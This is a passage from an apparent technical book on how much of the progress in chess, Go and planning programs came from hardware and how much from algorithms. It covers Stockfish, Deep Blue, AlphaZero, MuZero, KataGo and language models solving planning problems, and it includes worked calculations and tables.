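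A follow-up paper, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), moved that date to 1997. It replaced the first test's general speed ratings for old processors with measurements of how many positions Stockfish examined on them, which Hippke considers more reliable. Ordinary PC programs did not reach Kasparov's level until about 2006, so the newer algorithms were worth about ten years of hardware progress.

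Neither date is firm. In the follow-up, Stockfish 8 needs to search about 83,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2,850. A 33 MHz 386 from 1989 examined about 1,000 positions a second, so it would need about 83 seconds per move, within the roughly three minutes allowed in the 1997 match. On these figures, even a 1989 desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level. However, Hippke warns that the pairing of speeds with years may be off by a factor of a few for machines of that age, which also had very little memory. The ratings are also anchored to a list based on games between computers, where 2,850 may not represent the same strength as Kasparov's 2,850.

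The ratings are also noisy. Stockfish 8 gained 35 points and Houdini gained 93 when going from about 1 million to 2 million positions per move. The programs may really differ, but Hippke's results at the faster speeds seem to be based on about 100 games each, so the margin of error is roughly 40 points either way.

Given three minutes for a move, Deep Blue could examine about 36 billion positions, more than 400,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needed. That ratio greatly overstates what is known about algorithmic progress, because the two programs did different amounts of work on each position and nobody knows exactly how strong Deep Blue was. Regan estimated its rating at 2,850, plus or minus 190, from the quality of its moves in the 1997 match. By the same method, Kasparov played at only 2,585, far below his usual rating. The research group AI Impacts also points out that winning the match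 does not mean Deep Blue had the higher rating.

Deep Blue's performance also fell between the forecasts of two sides in an earlier argument about hardware. In 1990, after extensive matches between versions of their program, Hans Berliner and colleagues concluded that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. Feng-hsiung Hsu's team, whose machine later evolved into Deep Blue, projected that a search of 14 or 15 steps would reach a rating of 3,400.

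Regan credits much of the later software progress to two shortcuts. With *late move reductions*, the program searches the most promising moves to full depth and the others less deeply. With *null moves*, it lets the opponent move twice in a row. If the opponent's position is still bad, the program treats it as bad with normal turns too and skips the detailed search.

Unlike alpha-beta pruning, these shortcuts can miss good moves, but they cut the effective branching factor far below alpha-beta's best case of about 6. According to the Stockfish FAQ, version 15.1 has a branching factor of about 1.5 in deep searches. A machine 1,000 times as fast searches 3.9 steps deeper with a branching factor of 6, but 17 steps deeper with 1.5. Stockfish's steps are less thorough, though, because it discards over 90% of the moves and sometimes misses a short checkmate that a plain search would have found.

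### Old programs on new machines

Running new programs on old machines leaves out part of the improvement. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, distinguished better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers as sources of progress. Christiano proposed two measurements to separate them. The first is the factor by which the new program can reduce compute and still match the old program on old hardware. The second is the factor by which the old program must increase compute to match the new program on new hardware. If the second factor is larger, the difference is due to adaptation, a scale-dependent gain. Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a convincing version of the experiment.

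Hippke tried the second measurement in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, played 1,000 games against a current version of Stockfish on a modern computer and lost all of them. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, 1,129 points below Stockfish 13 on modern hardware. If the faster machine had narrowed the rating gap to 800, Rebel should have scored about 10 points in 1,000 games. Its score of zero could mean that hardware helped it surprisingly little, but the Elo formula may also fail for such unequal opponents. Rebel also lost time communicating through an adaptor. The match therefore gives no usable estimate of the hardware gain.

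A more even contest had taken place in 2014, after two strong players argued that chess programs had improved in the previous decade only because of faster computers. *Komodo 8* (Silver, 2014) describes a match in which a new program on a smartphone played a top program from 2006 on a desktop computer 50 times as fast. Regan reports that the phone won easily. Eight years of better algorithms were therefore worth more than a 50-fold speedup, at least at the speed of a phone.

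Hippke's most informative test compared Stockfish 3 from 2013 with Stockfish 13 from 2021. A good desktop processor could search 10 million positions a second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021, about 8 times as many. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13 (uncertainty range 30 to 35). With 8 times as much compute, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points.

The two versions were 379 points apart on an independent rating list and 631 points apart in the Stockfish team's own tests, which pit versions of the program against each other and tend to inflate differences. Hippke divided 189 by each of these figures and concluded that compute explains 30% to 50% of the progress and algorithms the rest.

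That calculation uses the wrong total. The list compares programs at equal computing power, so all 379 points come from algorithms, and the 189 points from hardware are additional.

| | 2013 processor | 2021 processor |
|---|---|---|
| **Stockfish 3** | 0 | 189 |
| **Stockfish 13** | 379 | 568 (if it gains as much from hardware) |

Hardware then accounts for 189 of 568 points, or 33%. With the team's own figure, it accounts for 189 of 820, or 23%. Hippke's 50% instead measures how much of the algorithmic gap faster hardware could have closed.

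The gains from hardware and algorithms can also be compared in doublings, without using the rating lists. The hardware gain, a factor of 8, is three doublings, and the algorithmic gain, a factor of 32, is five, so hardware contributed three of the eight doublings, or 38%. This is probably the best of the three estimates, because the rating lists do not fit the match results very well. If three doublings are worth 189 points, five should be worth about 315, or somewhat less with diminishing returns, but both published gaps are larger than that.

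Even 38% may be slightly too high for hardware's share. The 8-fold increase in speed counts all of a processor's cores, but Hippke simulated it with extra thinking time, which helps more than extra cores. Hippke also allowed any processor below about $1,000, so some of the increase may have come from spending more. However, the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and hardware's share could be different in longer ones. For 2013 to 2021, about a third is a reasonable estimate.

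### Half or nearly all?

Hardware accounts for more of the progress in studies of longer periods. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) used records from six areas to estimate that algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. Hardware's share would then be between a half and two thirds.

| Area | Progress | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | Solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year in competitions | None (same machines) |
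| Chess and Go | About 50 Elo points a year in chess and one handicap stone a year in Go | About half, with very noisy estimates for chess |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear (computing power used grew 10,000-fold) |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Operations research | Some integer programming solvers doubled in speed every year | None (same machines) |
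| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in accuracy | Not estimated |

Grace warned that people had picked out some of these examples, such as the physics simulations and integer programming, because progress had been fast.

For chess, the estimate of hardware's contribution depends on how many rating points each doubling of speed added. The rule of thumb on chess forums was 60. Coyle and Hampton estimate that single-task speed doubled every 2.4 years before 2005, so hardware would have added 25 points a year, or half of the total gain.

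Other evidence that Grace collected suggests a smaller effect. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which keeps a long-running rating list, moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times the cores and a 64-bit operating system. Programs gained 120 points on average. Grace subtracted estimates for the cores and the operating system, which left only 0 to 30 points for the doubled speed. At 30 points per doubling, hardware would have contributed a quarter of the annual progress.

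The same episode shows how easily a historical record can mix gains from hardware with gains from algorithms. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found steady progress on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018, apart from one jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. The list had introduced the new machines and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, at the same time. Two other lists that had not changed their hardware also recorded a jump, so at least part of the Swedish list's jump came from the program.

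For Go, Grace found that doubling compute added about 100 points in the middle of the range and less at higher levels. This was also consistent with hardware contributing about half of the progress.

Thompson and colleagues reached a much higher figure with a different method. They collected the Elo ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990, and fitted a straight line to the ratings against the logarithm of computing power.

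| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the regression | 31 | 104 |
| Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute | 242 | 246 |
| Variation in Elo that compute explains | 88% | 49% |
| Growth in compute per year | 38% | 95% |
| Total Elo gain per year | 37.6 | 84 |
| Elo gain per year that the line attributes to compute | 34 | 71 |

The last row is calculated from the others. For chess, 38% annual growth in compute is 0.14 of a tenfold increase. At 242 points per tenfold increase, that gives about 34 points a year, or 90% of the annual gain. The same calculation gives 85% for Go, although Go's total gain is an average since the 1970s and its growth in compute covers only the years since 1990.

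The share of rating variation that compute explains can differ from the share of progress it accounts for. In Go, compute explains only 49% of the variation in ratings, but by the same fitted line it accounts for 85% of the annual gain. Explained variation measures how closely programs lie to the line, and Go programs lie further from it than chess programs do because those with similar compute often differed by hundreds of points. Those differences are weak evidence of why Go programs improved over time.

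The slope can also overstate the effect of compute, because algorithms improved while compute grew. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute adds only 121 points to a chess program's rating, and that better algorithms add 17 points every year regardless of compute. At 38% growth a year, compute takes 7.1 years to increase tenfold, and in that time algorithms add another 121 points. A regression on compute alone would still give a slope of 242 points per tenfold increase and explain nearly all of the variation, although compute caused only half of the gain.

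The chess data are vulnerable to this problem because the year alone explains 88% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. The same problem affected an earlier analysis by Levy and Newborn. They supported an estimate of 200 points per step of search with the fact that chess programs had gained that much for each step that hardware added between 1978 and 1989. Grace observed that this inference requires software to have made almost no progress over those 11 years.

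Thompson and colleagues defend a causal interpretation by citing engineers' experiments, which show that more compute improves results, and the large sums that people paid for it. This is good evidence that compute helps, but it doesn't establish that a tenfold increase adds 242 points. Their figure also includes the effect of the algorithm changes needed to use the extra compute, which Christiano wanted to measure separately as adaptation.

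In their supplement, the researchers also test whether changes in compute go with changes in rating, which removes any steady trend the two share. For Go, the gain per tenfold increase in compute falls only slightly, to 209 points. For chess it falls to 93, with a standard error of 55, and compute explains 3% of the variation. They note that this test is demanding because programmers need time to take advantage of new hardware. The chess version also has a typical error of 1,767 points, compared with 180 in the main regression, so it is too noisy to confirm or refute the original estimate.

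Another problem is that the study measures growth in chess compute in positions per second, which software also affects. For example, programmers learned to store the location of each kind of piece as a 64-bit number, so that a processor could update a rook's possible moves in two cycles. This lets a program examine more positions per second on the same hardware, but the study would count the speedup as more compute.

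The disagreement with Grace is smaller than it appears from the headline figures. The regression implies 73 points per doubling, close to the forum rule of 60. At 60 points per doubling, with compute growing by 38% a year, compute contributes 28 points a year. That is 56% of Grace's 50 points a year, but 74% of the 37.6 that Thompson and colleagues found. The totals differ because Grace relied largely on lists of computer games since the 1980s, while Thompson and colleagues went back to 1957 and used games against humans until 2006. The 38% growth also includes spending on larger machines, as with Deep Blue, so it is not purely a hardware gain.

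Compute plausibly accounts for half or somewhat more of chess engines' improvement in the decades before 2005, when processors sped up quickly and each doubling probably added more playing strength. The regression's 90% is probably too high, because it also counts algorithmic progress from the same period.

### A small neural network inside the search

A change to Stockfish in 2020 made it even harder to separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware. Earlier versions scored positions with a hand-designed formula based on features such as material and king safety. Version 12 added a small neural network to score them, called NNUE (for "efficiently updatable neural network") and first developed for shogi, or Japanese chess.

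A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recalculates only the affected parts. An ordinary processor does this in less than a microsecond. According to the Stockfish FAQ, graphics processors could not run such a quick network efficiently, especially with alpha-beta search.

The network made Stockfish stronger even though, according to the Chess Programming Wiki, it roughly halved the number of positions searched per second. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of 93 points over 60,000 very fast games. If doubling the speed added 131 points in such games, as in the later tests, the slower search took away about that much, and the network's more accurate evaluation would have added over 200 points at an equal number of positions. *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts the improvement over version 11 at about 130 points, but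 that includes the effect of other changes.

Stockfish 12 shifted some computing from the game to the training of its neural network, and none of the experiments in this chapter measure training compute. The developers used graphics processors to train the network on millions of positions that a search had already evaluated. The network learned to immediately estimate roughly what a search of moderate depth would find. Stockfish 12 searched fewer positions per second than its predecessor, so measuring compute by that rate would make its whole improvement look algorithmic.

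Hippke's comparison has the same gap, because Stockfish 13 uses such a network and Stockfish 3 does not. Part of Stockfish 13's 32-fold advantage therefore came from hardware that nobody counted. Christiano had asked experimenters to exclude knowledge that took more computing to produce than the older program's developers could have afforded, or at least to measure its effect, but nobody has done either for Stockfish 13.

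## Game programs that learn what to search

Stockfish scores positions with a neural network, but people wrote the rules that decide which moves it searches. Since 2015, other programs have also learned which moves to search. They examine far fewer positions during a game but use far more computing in training, so any estimate of how much of their progress came from hardware and how much from algorithms has to include training as well as play.

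### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search never worked well for Go, where a position often has more than 200 legal moves and nobody found a quick formula that scored positions reliably. From 2006 onwards, Go programs turned to *Monte Carlo tree search*, which grows its tree unevenly and spends most of its effort on moves that have done well so far. It repeats four steps, which together make one *simulation*:

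1. **Select.** The program starts at the current position and follows the most promising moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it.
2. **Expand.** It adds that position to the tree.
3. **Evaluate.** It estimates the result from there. Early programs played the rest of the game with random or nearly random moves and recorded who won.
4. **Back up.** It includes the result in the running average of every move on the path, reversing the sign at each step because one player's gain is the other's loss.

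Programs with a neural network typically select the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*)).

*Q*(*a*) is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P*(*a*) is the probability the network gave the move before any search. *N*(*a*) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, and *N* is the total for all moves from the position. The constant *c* controls how much the program explores. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) used 1.5 for training. The following made-up example, with three moves and 16 simulations, uses the same value.

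| Move | *P*(*a*) | *N*(*a*) | *Q*(*a*) | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The next simulation tries B. Suppose it finds a strong reply and evaluates the new position at −0.40. B's average falls to (5 × 0.20 − 0.40) / 6 = 0.10 and its total to 0.37, while A's total rises to 0.44, so the program tries A next. It will eventually return to C, because C's bonus grows with √*N* until the program tries it again. When the search ends, the program usually plays the move it has tried most often.

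### Search results as training targets

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used two neural networks to guide this search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Its policy network, which supplied the probabilities *P*(*a*), first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Its value network estimated who would win, and the program combined that estimate with the result of a fast playout. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

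AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used neither human games nor playouts. It had a single network, which took a position and returned both the move probabilities *p* and an expected result *v*. The network started with random weights and played against itself, running 1,600 simulations for each move. Because the search usually chose better moves than the network's first guess, its results could serve as training targets. For each position the program stored π, the share of simulations that went to each move, and *z*, the final result of the game. Training then adjusted the network to reduce

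(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

plus a small penalty on large weights.

In the example, the network gave the three moves probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If 800 simulations are split 200, 560 and 40 among those moves, the targets are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The second part of the formula is 1.09 for the network's original probabilities and falls to its minimum of 0.75 when the probabilities match the targets. If the network predicted a result of 0.1 and the player won, the first part is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produce better targets.

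After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A network of the same design trained on human games predicted professional players' moves better but played worse.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi. The program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules of each game. In 100 chess games against the 2016 version of Stockfish, it won 28 and drew 72, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. But AlphaZero ran a large network on four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), while Stockfish used 64 threads, so the match did not compare the two methods on equal hardware.

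Alpha-beta search remained competitive after AlphaZero's success. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish, an alpha-beta program that by then had its own small neural network, and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

MuZero also learned a substitute for the rules. AlphaZero's search uses ordinary code to work out the position after each move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) replaced that code with trained functions. One turns the current board or video-game screen into a list of numbers, the internal state. Another takes an internal state and a possible action, and predicts the next internal state and any immediate reward. A third estimates the move probabilities and expected result from an internal state.

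MuZero's internal state does not have to resemble a real board, because the program is trained only to predict moves, results and rewards. It receives the list of legal moves for the current position but not for the imagined positions further down the tree. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record across 57 Atari video games, whose rules nobody had written in a form that a planner could use.

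### What search adds to a trained network

AlphaGo Zero's final network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. Search during play therefore added 2,130 points. Even without search, the network was almost as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo, which had a rating of 3,144 with search on 176 graphics processors.

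Braun's chess program, which uses AlphaZero's method, shows how the benefit changes with the amount of search.

| Simulations per move | Rating | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 399 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The ratings come from matches of 100 games against a weakened Stockfish, and at low simulation counts they vary by up to 128 points depending on the opponent. The decline in the last two rows resembles the diminishing returns of alpha-beta programs. Part of the decline may occur because the larger searches evaluate several positions at once, so each simulation is based on slightly less information.

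Turning search off after training does not remove its influence, because the network has already learned from search results. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) therefore trained versions of MuZero that used search for only some purposes. They tested them on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small 9 × 9 board. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained network and 100% is the score of the full program.

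| Where the program used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| For both purposes in training | 90.3% |
| In training and in the final test | 100% |

The first four rows form a two-by-two table like those in earlier chapters. Better targets alone add 21.8 points, better actions alone add 20.0, and the two together add 43.6, so there is almost no interaction. However, Hamrick and colleagues compared the versions after equal numbers of learning steps, not equal amounts of compute, so the results do not show whether the extra search was worth the compute it used.

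Search in the final test added less than 10 points, and only 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task in which a jointed arm must swing itself upright, benefited strongly. Raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate. Schrittwieser and colleagues similarly found that MuZero kept improving in Go with searches of up to ten seconds, 100 times as long as those in training, but stopped improving in Atari games at about 100 simulations. A faster computer at decision time would therefore help MuZero play Go but hardly improve its Atari scores at all.

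### Chess without explicit search

A network can also learn from another program's search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict Stockfish's scores. During a game, the network scores each legal move once and plays the one with the highest score.

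The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Its rating against other programs was only 2,299, so whether it plays at "grandmaster level" depends heavily on the opponents. In the researchers' tournament, which included AlphaZero and Leela with and without search, it also had a rating of 2,299, compared with 2,711 for the Stockfish setting that had produced its training data.

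| | Policy network alone | Value network alone | 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AlphaZero** | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| **Leela Chess Zero** | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Search added between 440 and 693 points, depending on the program and on which network is the baseline. The value network's figures already include one move of lookahead, because it has to evaluate the position after each of roughly 30 legal moves.

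The search behind the transformer's play was done before the game. Stockfish's 15.3 billion evaluations would have taken a single processor more than 24 years, and training the transformer took further compute. If we counted only the compute used during a game, the benefit of this earlier work would look like an improvement in algorithms, as it would with Stockfish's own network.

Later networks that play without search also learned from programs that search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes one that learned from Stockfish 17. Leela's developers also adopted transformers, but they aimed for playing strength rather than imitation of another engine, according to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024). *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that Leela's BT4 network plays at grandmaster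 level using only its move probabilities. The paper's own match, a 5–0 win over a person rated above 2,100, is weak evidence for that, since grandmasters have much higher ratings. BT4 also learned from games played with Monte Carlo tree search.

Language models that learned mainly from text have done worse at chess. In the study by Ruoss and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct had a rating of 1,755 against programs on Lichess. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, no known language model had reached competition level by reasoning in words, but the paper's leading example, OpenAI's o3, dates from 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Other researchers put an explicit search around the model. In the tree-of-thought method, mentioned in the chapter on classical planners, the model proposes steps and a program chooses which to explore.

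### Exchanging training for search

If a network can learn from the results of search, a developer can choose between training it longer and letting it search longer in each game. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this trade-off for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces to connect opposite sides of the board. Hex has the same rules on a board of any size, so Jones could make the problem harder by changing only the board size.

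Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The *compute frontier* is the best rating that any of them reached with a given amount of training compute. It is flat at first, while the networks play almost at random, then rises steadily and flattens again at perfect play, which Jones set to a rating of zero. On the rising part, the fitted rating is

510 × log₁₀ *C* − 430 × *n* − 4,400,

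where *C* is the number of operations in training and *n* the width of the board.

Ten times as much compute adds about 500 points. Widening the board by one row lowers playing strength by 430 points, which takes about 7 times as much compute to recover. Perfect play on the 9 × 9 board took just under three hours of training on one graphics card. If the pattern continues beyond the tested sizes, an 11 × 11 board would take 49 times as long, or about six days. A card ten times as fast would extend perfect play by only 1.2 rows in the same time. Learning therefore has the same kind of logarithmic limit as blind search, at least in Hex.

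The networks normally examined 64 positions per move. Jones varied this number between 1 and 512 and compared networks at different stages of training. On the 9 × 9 board, a network with ten times as much training compute could reach the same rating with about one-fifteenth as much compute during play.

Suppose a program must examine 450 positions per move to reach a certain rating after its network has trained for one hour, but only about 30 after ten hours. The extra nine hours of training save 420 evaluations per move. If the card evaluates 100,000 positions a second, nine hours is enough time for 3.24 billion evaluations, so the extra training saves more computation than it used after about 7.7 million moves, or about 260,000 games at 30 moves per game. A website with many players would therefore benefit from longer training, while someone preparing for one tournament would play too few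 games to recover the training time and would do better to let the program search longer.

Jones had thought of compute during play as much "cheaper" than compute in training, and was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. Jones's explanation is that search during play only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. No amount of training, however, can reduce the search below one evaluation per move.

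The rate at which search can replace training probably differs between games and networks. Braun trained a small chess network, with 13.4 times fewer parameters than the main network, on positions from the main network's games. The small network reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 simulations per move. The main network reached 2,925 with 1,000, so even 100 times as much search did not make up for the smaller network. This does not contradict Jones, because the two networks differ in size as well as training. Developers of language models face a similar choice between more training and longer reasoning, which the next chapter covers.

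### Fewer chips in play, more in training

Successive versions of AlphaGo became much stronger while using fewer chips to play. The ratings below come from the AlphaGo Zero paper by Silver and colleagues, and every version had five seconds per move.

| Version | Chips used in play | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
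| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero was rated 1,446 Elo points higher than AlphaGo Lee while playing on a twelfth as many TPUs. More hardware during play cannot explain that improvement, even though compute accounted for most of the long-run progress in Go in the previous chapter's regression.

The table leaves out training. In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero generated 4.9 million games, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. At 200 moves per game, one machine playing one game at a time would have needed more than 12 years to produce them. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and another 64, of a newer type, to train the networks.

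Silver and colleagues isolated part of the algorithmic gain by training four networks on the same games and giving each the same thinking time. Two of the networks used *residual* layers, which add their output to their input and make deep networks easier to train. These layers raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about another 600.

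KataGo provides a cleaner measurement of progress in the learning method. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compared it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero. ELF had trained on 2,000 Nvidia V100 graphics processors for a total of about 74 processor-years. KataGo trained for 1.4 processor-years on the same type of chip and then beat ELF by 239 games to 161, a compute-equivalent gain of at least about 50. Wu also removed KataGo's main techniques one at a time and measured how much longer training took to reach the same strength.

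| Technique | Speedup of training |
|---|---|
| Predicting the final score and who will own each point on the board | 1.65 |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | 1.60 |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 |
| Mixing quick and thorough searches | 1.37 |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 |
| Forcing extra tries of unlikely moves, then removing the useless ones from the targets | 1.25 |

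The most valuable technique gives the network feedback on who owns each point at the end of the game. This shows which part of the board the network misjudged, while the result of a lost game shows only that it lost. Another technique mixes thorough searches with quick ones. Learning to predict results takes many finished games, but learning to choose moves takes thorough searches, which slow each game down. KataGo therefore searched thoroughly on a quarter of its turns, recorded only those for training, and played the rest quickly.

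The six factors multiply to 9.1, which is 56% of the 50-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. Wu thinks 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the two-day tests ended. If so, their gains are scale-dependent. Differences in software infrastructure probably explain some of the remainder.

KataGo's training compute still grew despite these efficiency gains. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a study of attacks on KataGo, the program's later networks took the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a V100 GPU to train, compared with 513 for the original. KataGo's later progress therefore reflects both the better method and a 29-fold increase in compute.

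EfficientZero, a program based on MuZero, reduced the amount of game experience needed for learning. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave it only two hours of experience in each game. Its median score was 109% of a human player's, and its mean was 194%. The earlier program DQN had a median of 96% and a mean of 220%, but needed 500 times as much experience.

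EfficientZero learned more from each screen. For example, it trained its predicted internal states to match those computed from the screens that followed. It also predicted the total reward over several steps, which is easier than predicting exactly when a point will be lost.

A program can learn from much less experience without using less compute. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one version of MuZero on 20 billion Atari frames and another on 200 million. The second version repeated its searches on old games with the latest network. Both took 12 hours and a million training steps. Needing less experience would matter a great deal for a robot that wears out with use, but it is weak evidence of how much progress came from hardware.

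### Methods that depend on their chips

Braun trained the 2026 chess program in two and a half days on eight consumer graphics cards. Renting the cards cost $43.20, not counting the experiments needed to develop the method. Training AlphaZero had taken thousands of TPUs, but Braun did not run the original AlphaZero method on the same cards, so the comparison does not show how much of the fall in cost came from cheaper hardware and how much from better algorithms.

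Much of Braun's work was adapting the method to graphics processors. A graphics processor is efficient only when it evaluates many positions at once, but a tree search needs the result of one simulation to choose the next. Each of Braun's self-play processes therefore ran 512 games at once and sent their positions to the processor in batches. Operation counts predicted speed poorly. One network needed 23% less arithmetic than a slightly wider one but evaluated 7% fewer positions a second.

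Braun also used the cards' fast arithmetic on 8-bit integers. An ordinary network converted to 8-bit numbers kept the same preferred move in only 13% to 26% of positions, so Braun had to redesign the layers to keep their values within a small range and train the network to tolerate rounding. The larger of the two networks in the final run was then 39% faster. This speedup is an interaction in the strict sense because it required both the chip feature and the new design.

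The interaction between algorithms and hardware is much larger over decades. The largest network in KataGo's original run has 20 blocks, each with two layers that combine 256 channels over 3 × 3 neighbourhoods of a 19 × 19 board, so one evaluation takes about 17 billion operations. A desktop computer from the mid-1990s, if it managed 100 million operations a second and had enough memory, could have evaluated one position in just under three minutes, and so could have played respectable Go with a finished network and no search. But KataGo's first two days of training, which brought it to roughly professional strength, used the equivalent of 2.5 billion such evaluations and would have taken the old computer more than 13,000 years.

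The effects of hardware and algorithms can be separated by comparing two learning methods on the same chip, such as KataGo and ELF, or by running one trained network on different machines. Dividing the credit for the rise of self-taught programs as a whole makes little sense, because they depended on both. On a 1990s computer, the learning method would have produced nothing useful in a human lifetime, and a modern graphics processor would have improved the hand-written Go programs of that period only a little.

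## Language models as planners

A language model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, whereas the game programs of the previous chapter learned by playing. When someone asks a language model for a plan, it writes down one action after another. For years this worked badly, but by early 2026 the best models solved about as many competition problems as the best classical planners, while using far more computing power.

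### Competition problems as text

PlanBench, a common early test, includes problems about rearranging stacks of at most five blocks, none of which needs more than 16 actions. Language models could not reliably solve even such small problems. In 2025 Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp still wrote in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that such models "fail to plan reliably". Later that year they reached the opposite conclusion in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they have since updated with newer models.

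The test used eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, with 45 new problems for each to reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. The block-stacking problems had up to 477 blocks, and some plans had more than 1,000 actions. Each model received the problem in PDDL, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had to write a complete plan without running any other program, and a validator checked the plan. For comparison, LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, were run on the same problems with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each.

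| System | Problems solved (of 360) | Solved with names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| **LAMA** | 204 | 204 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| **DecStar** | 227 | 227 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| **Scorpion Maidu** | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The last column shows whether the models rely on the meaning of words such as "drive" and "truck". Classical planners ignore names, so their scores stay the same. GPT-5 lost a quarter of its solutions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%.

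Random names do not fully hide a domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure. For example, it identified a grid with pushable objects as Sokoban. Earlier exposure to similar problems may have helped it in those four domains. But when the names were randomised, it lost 7 of its 104 solutions there and 7 of its 141 in the four domains it never recognised, so recognition cannot explain much of its score.

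Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners depends on Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, where it solved 21 more problems than Scorpion Maidu. Without that domain, Scorpion Maidu leads 211 to 201. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 problems, more than any model did, although nobody could have known the right choices beforehand.

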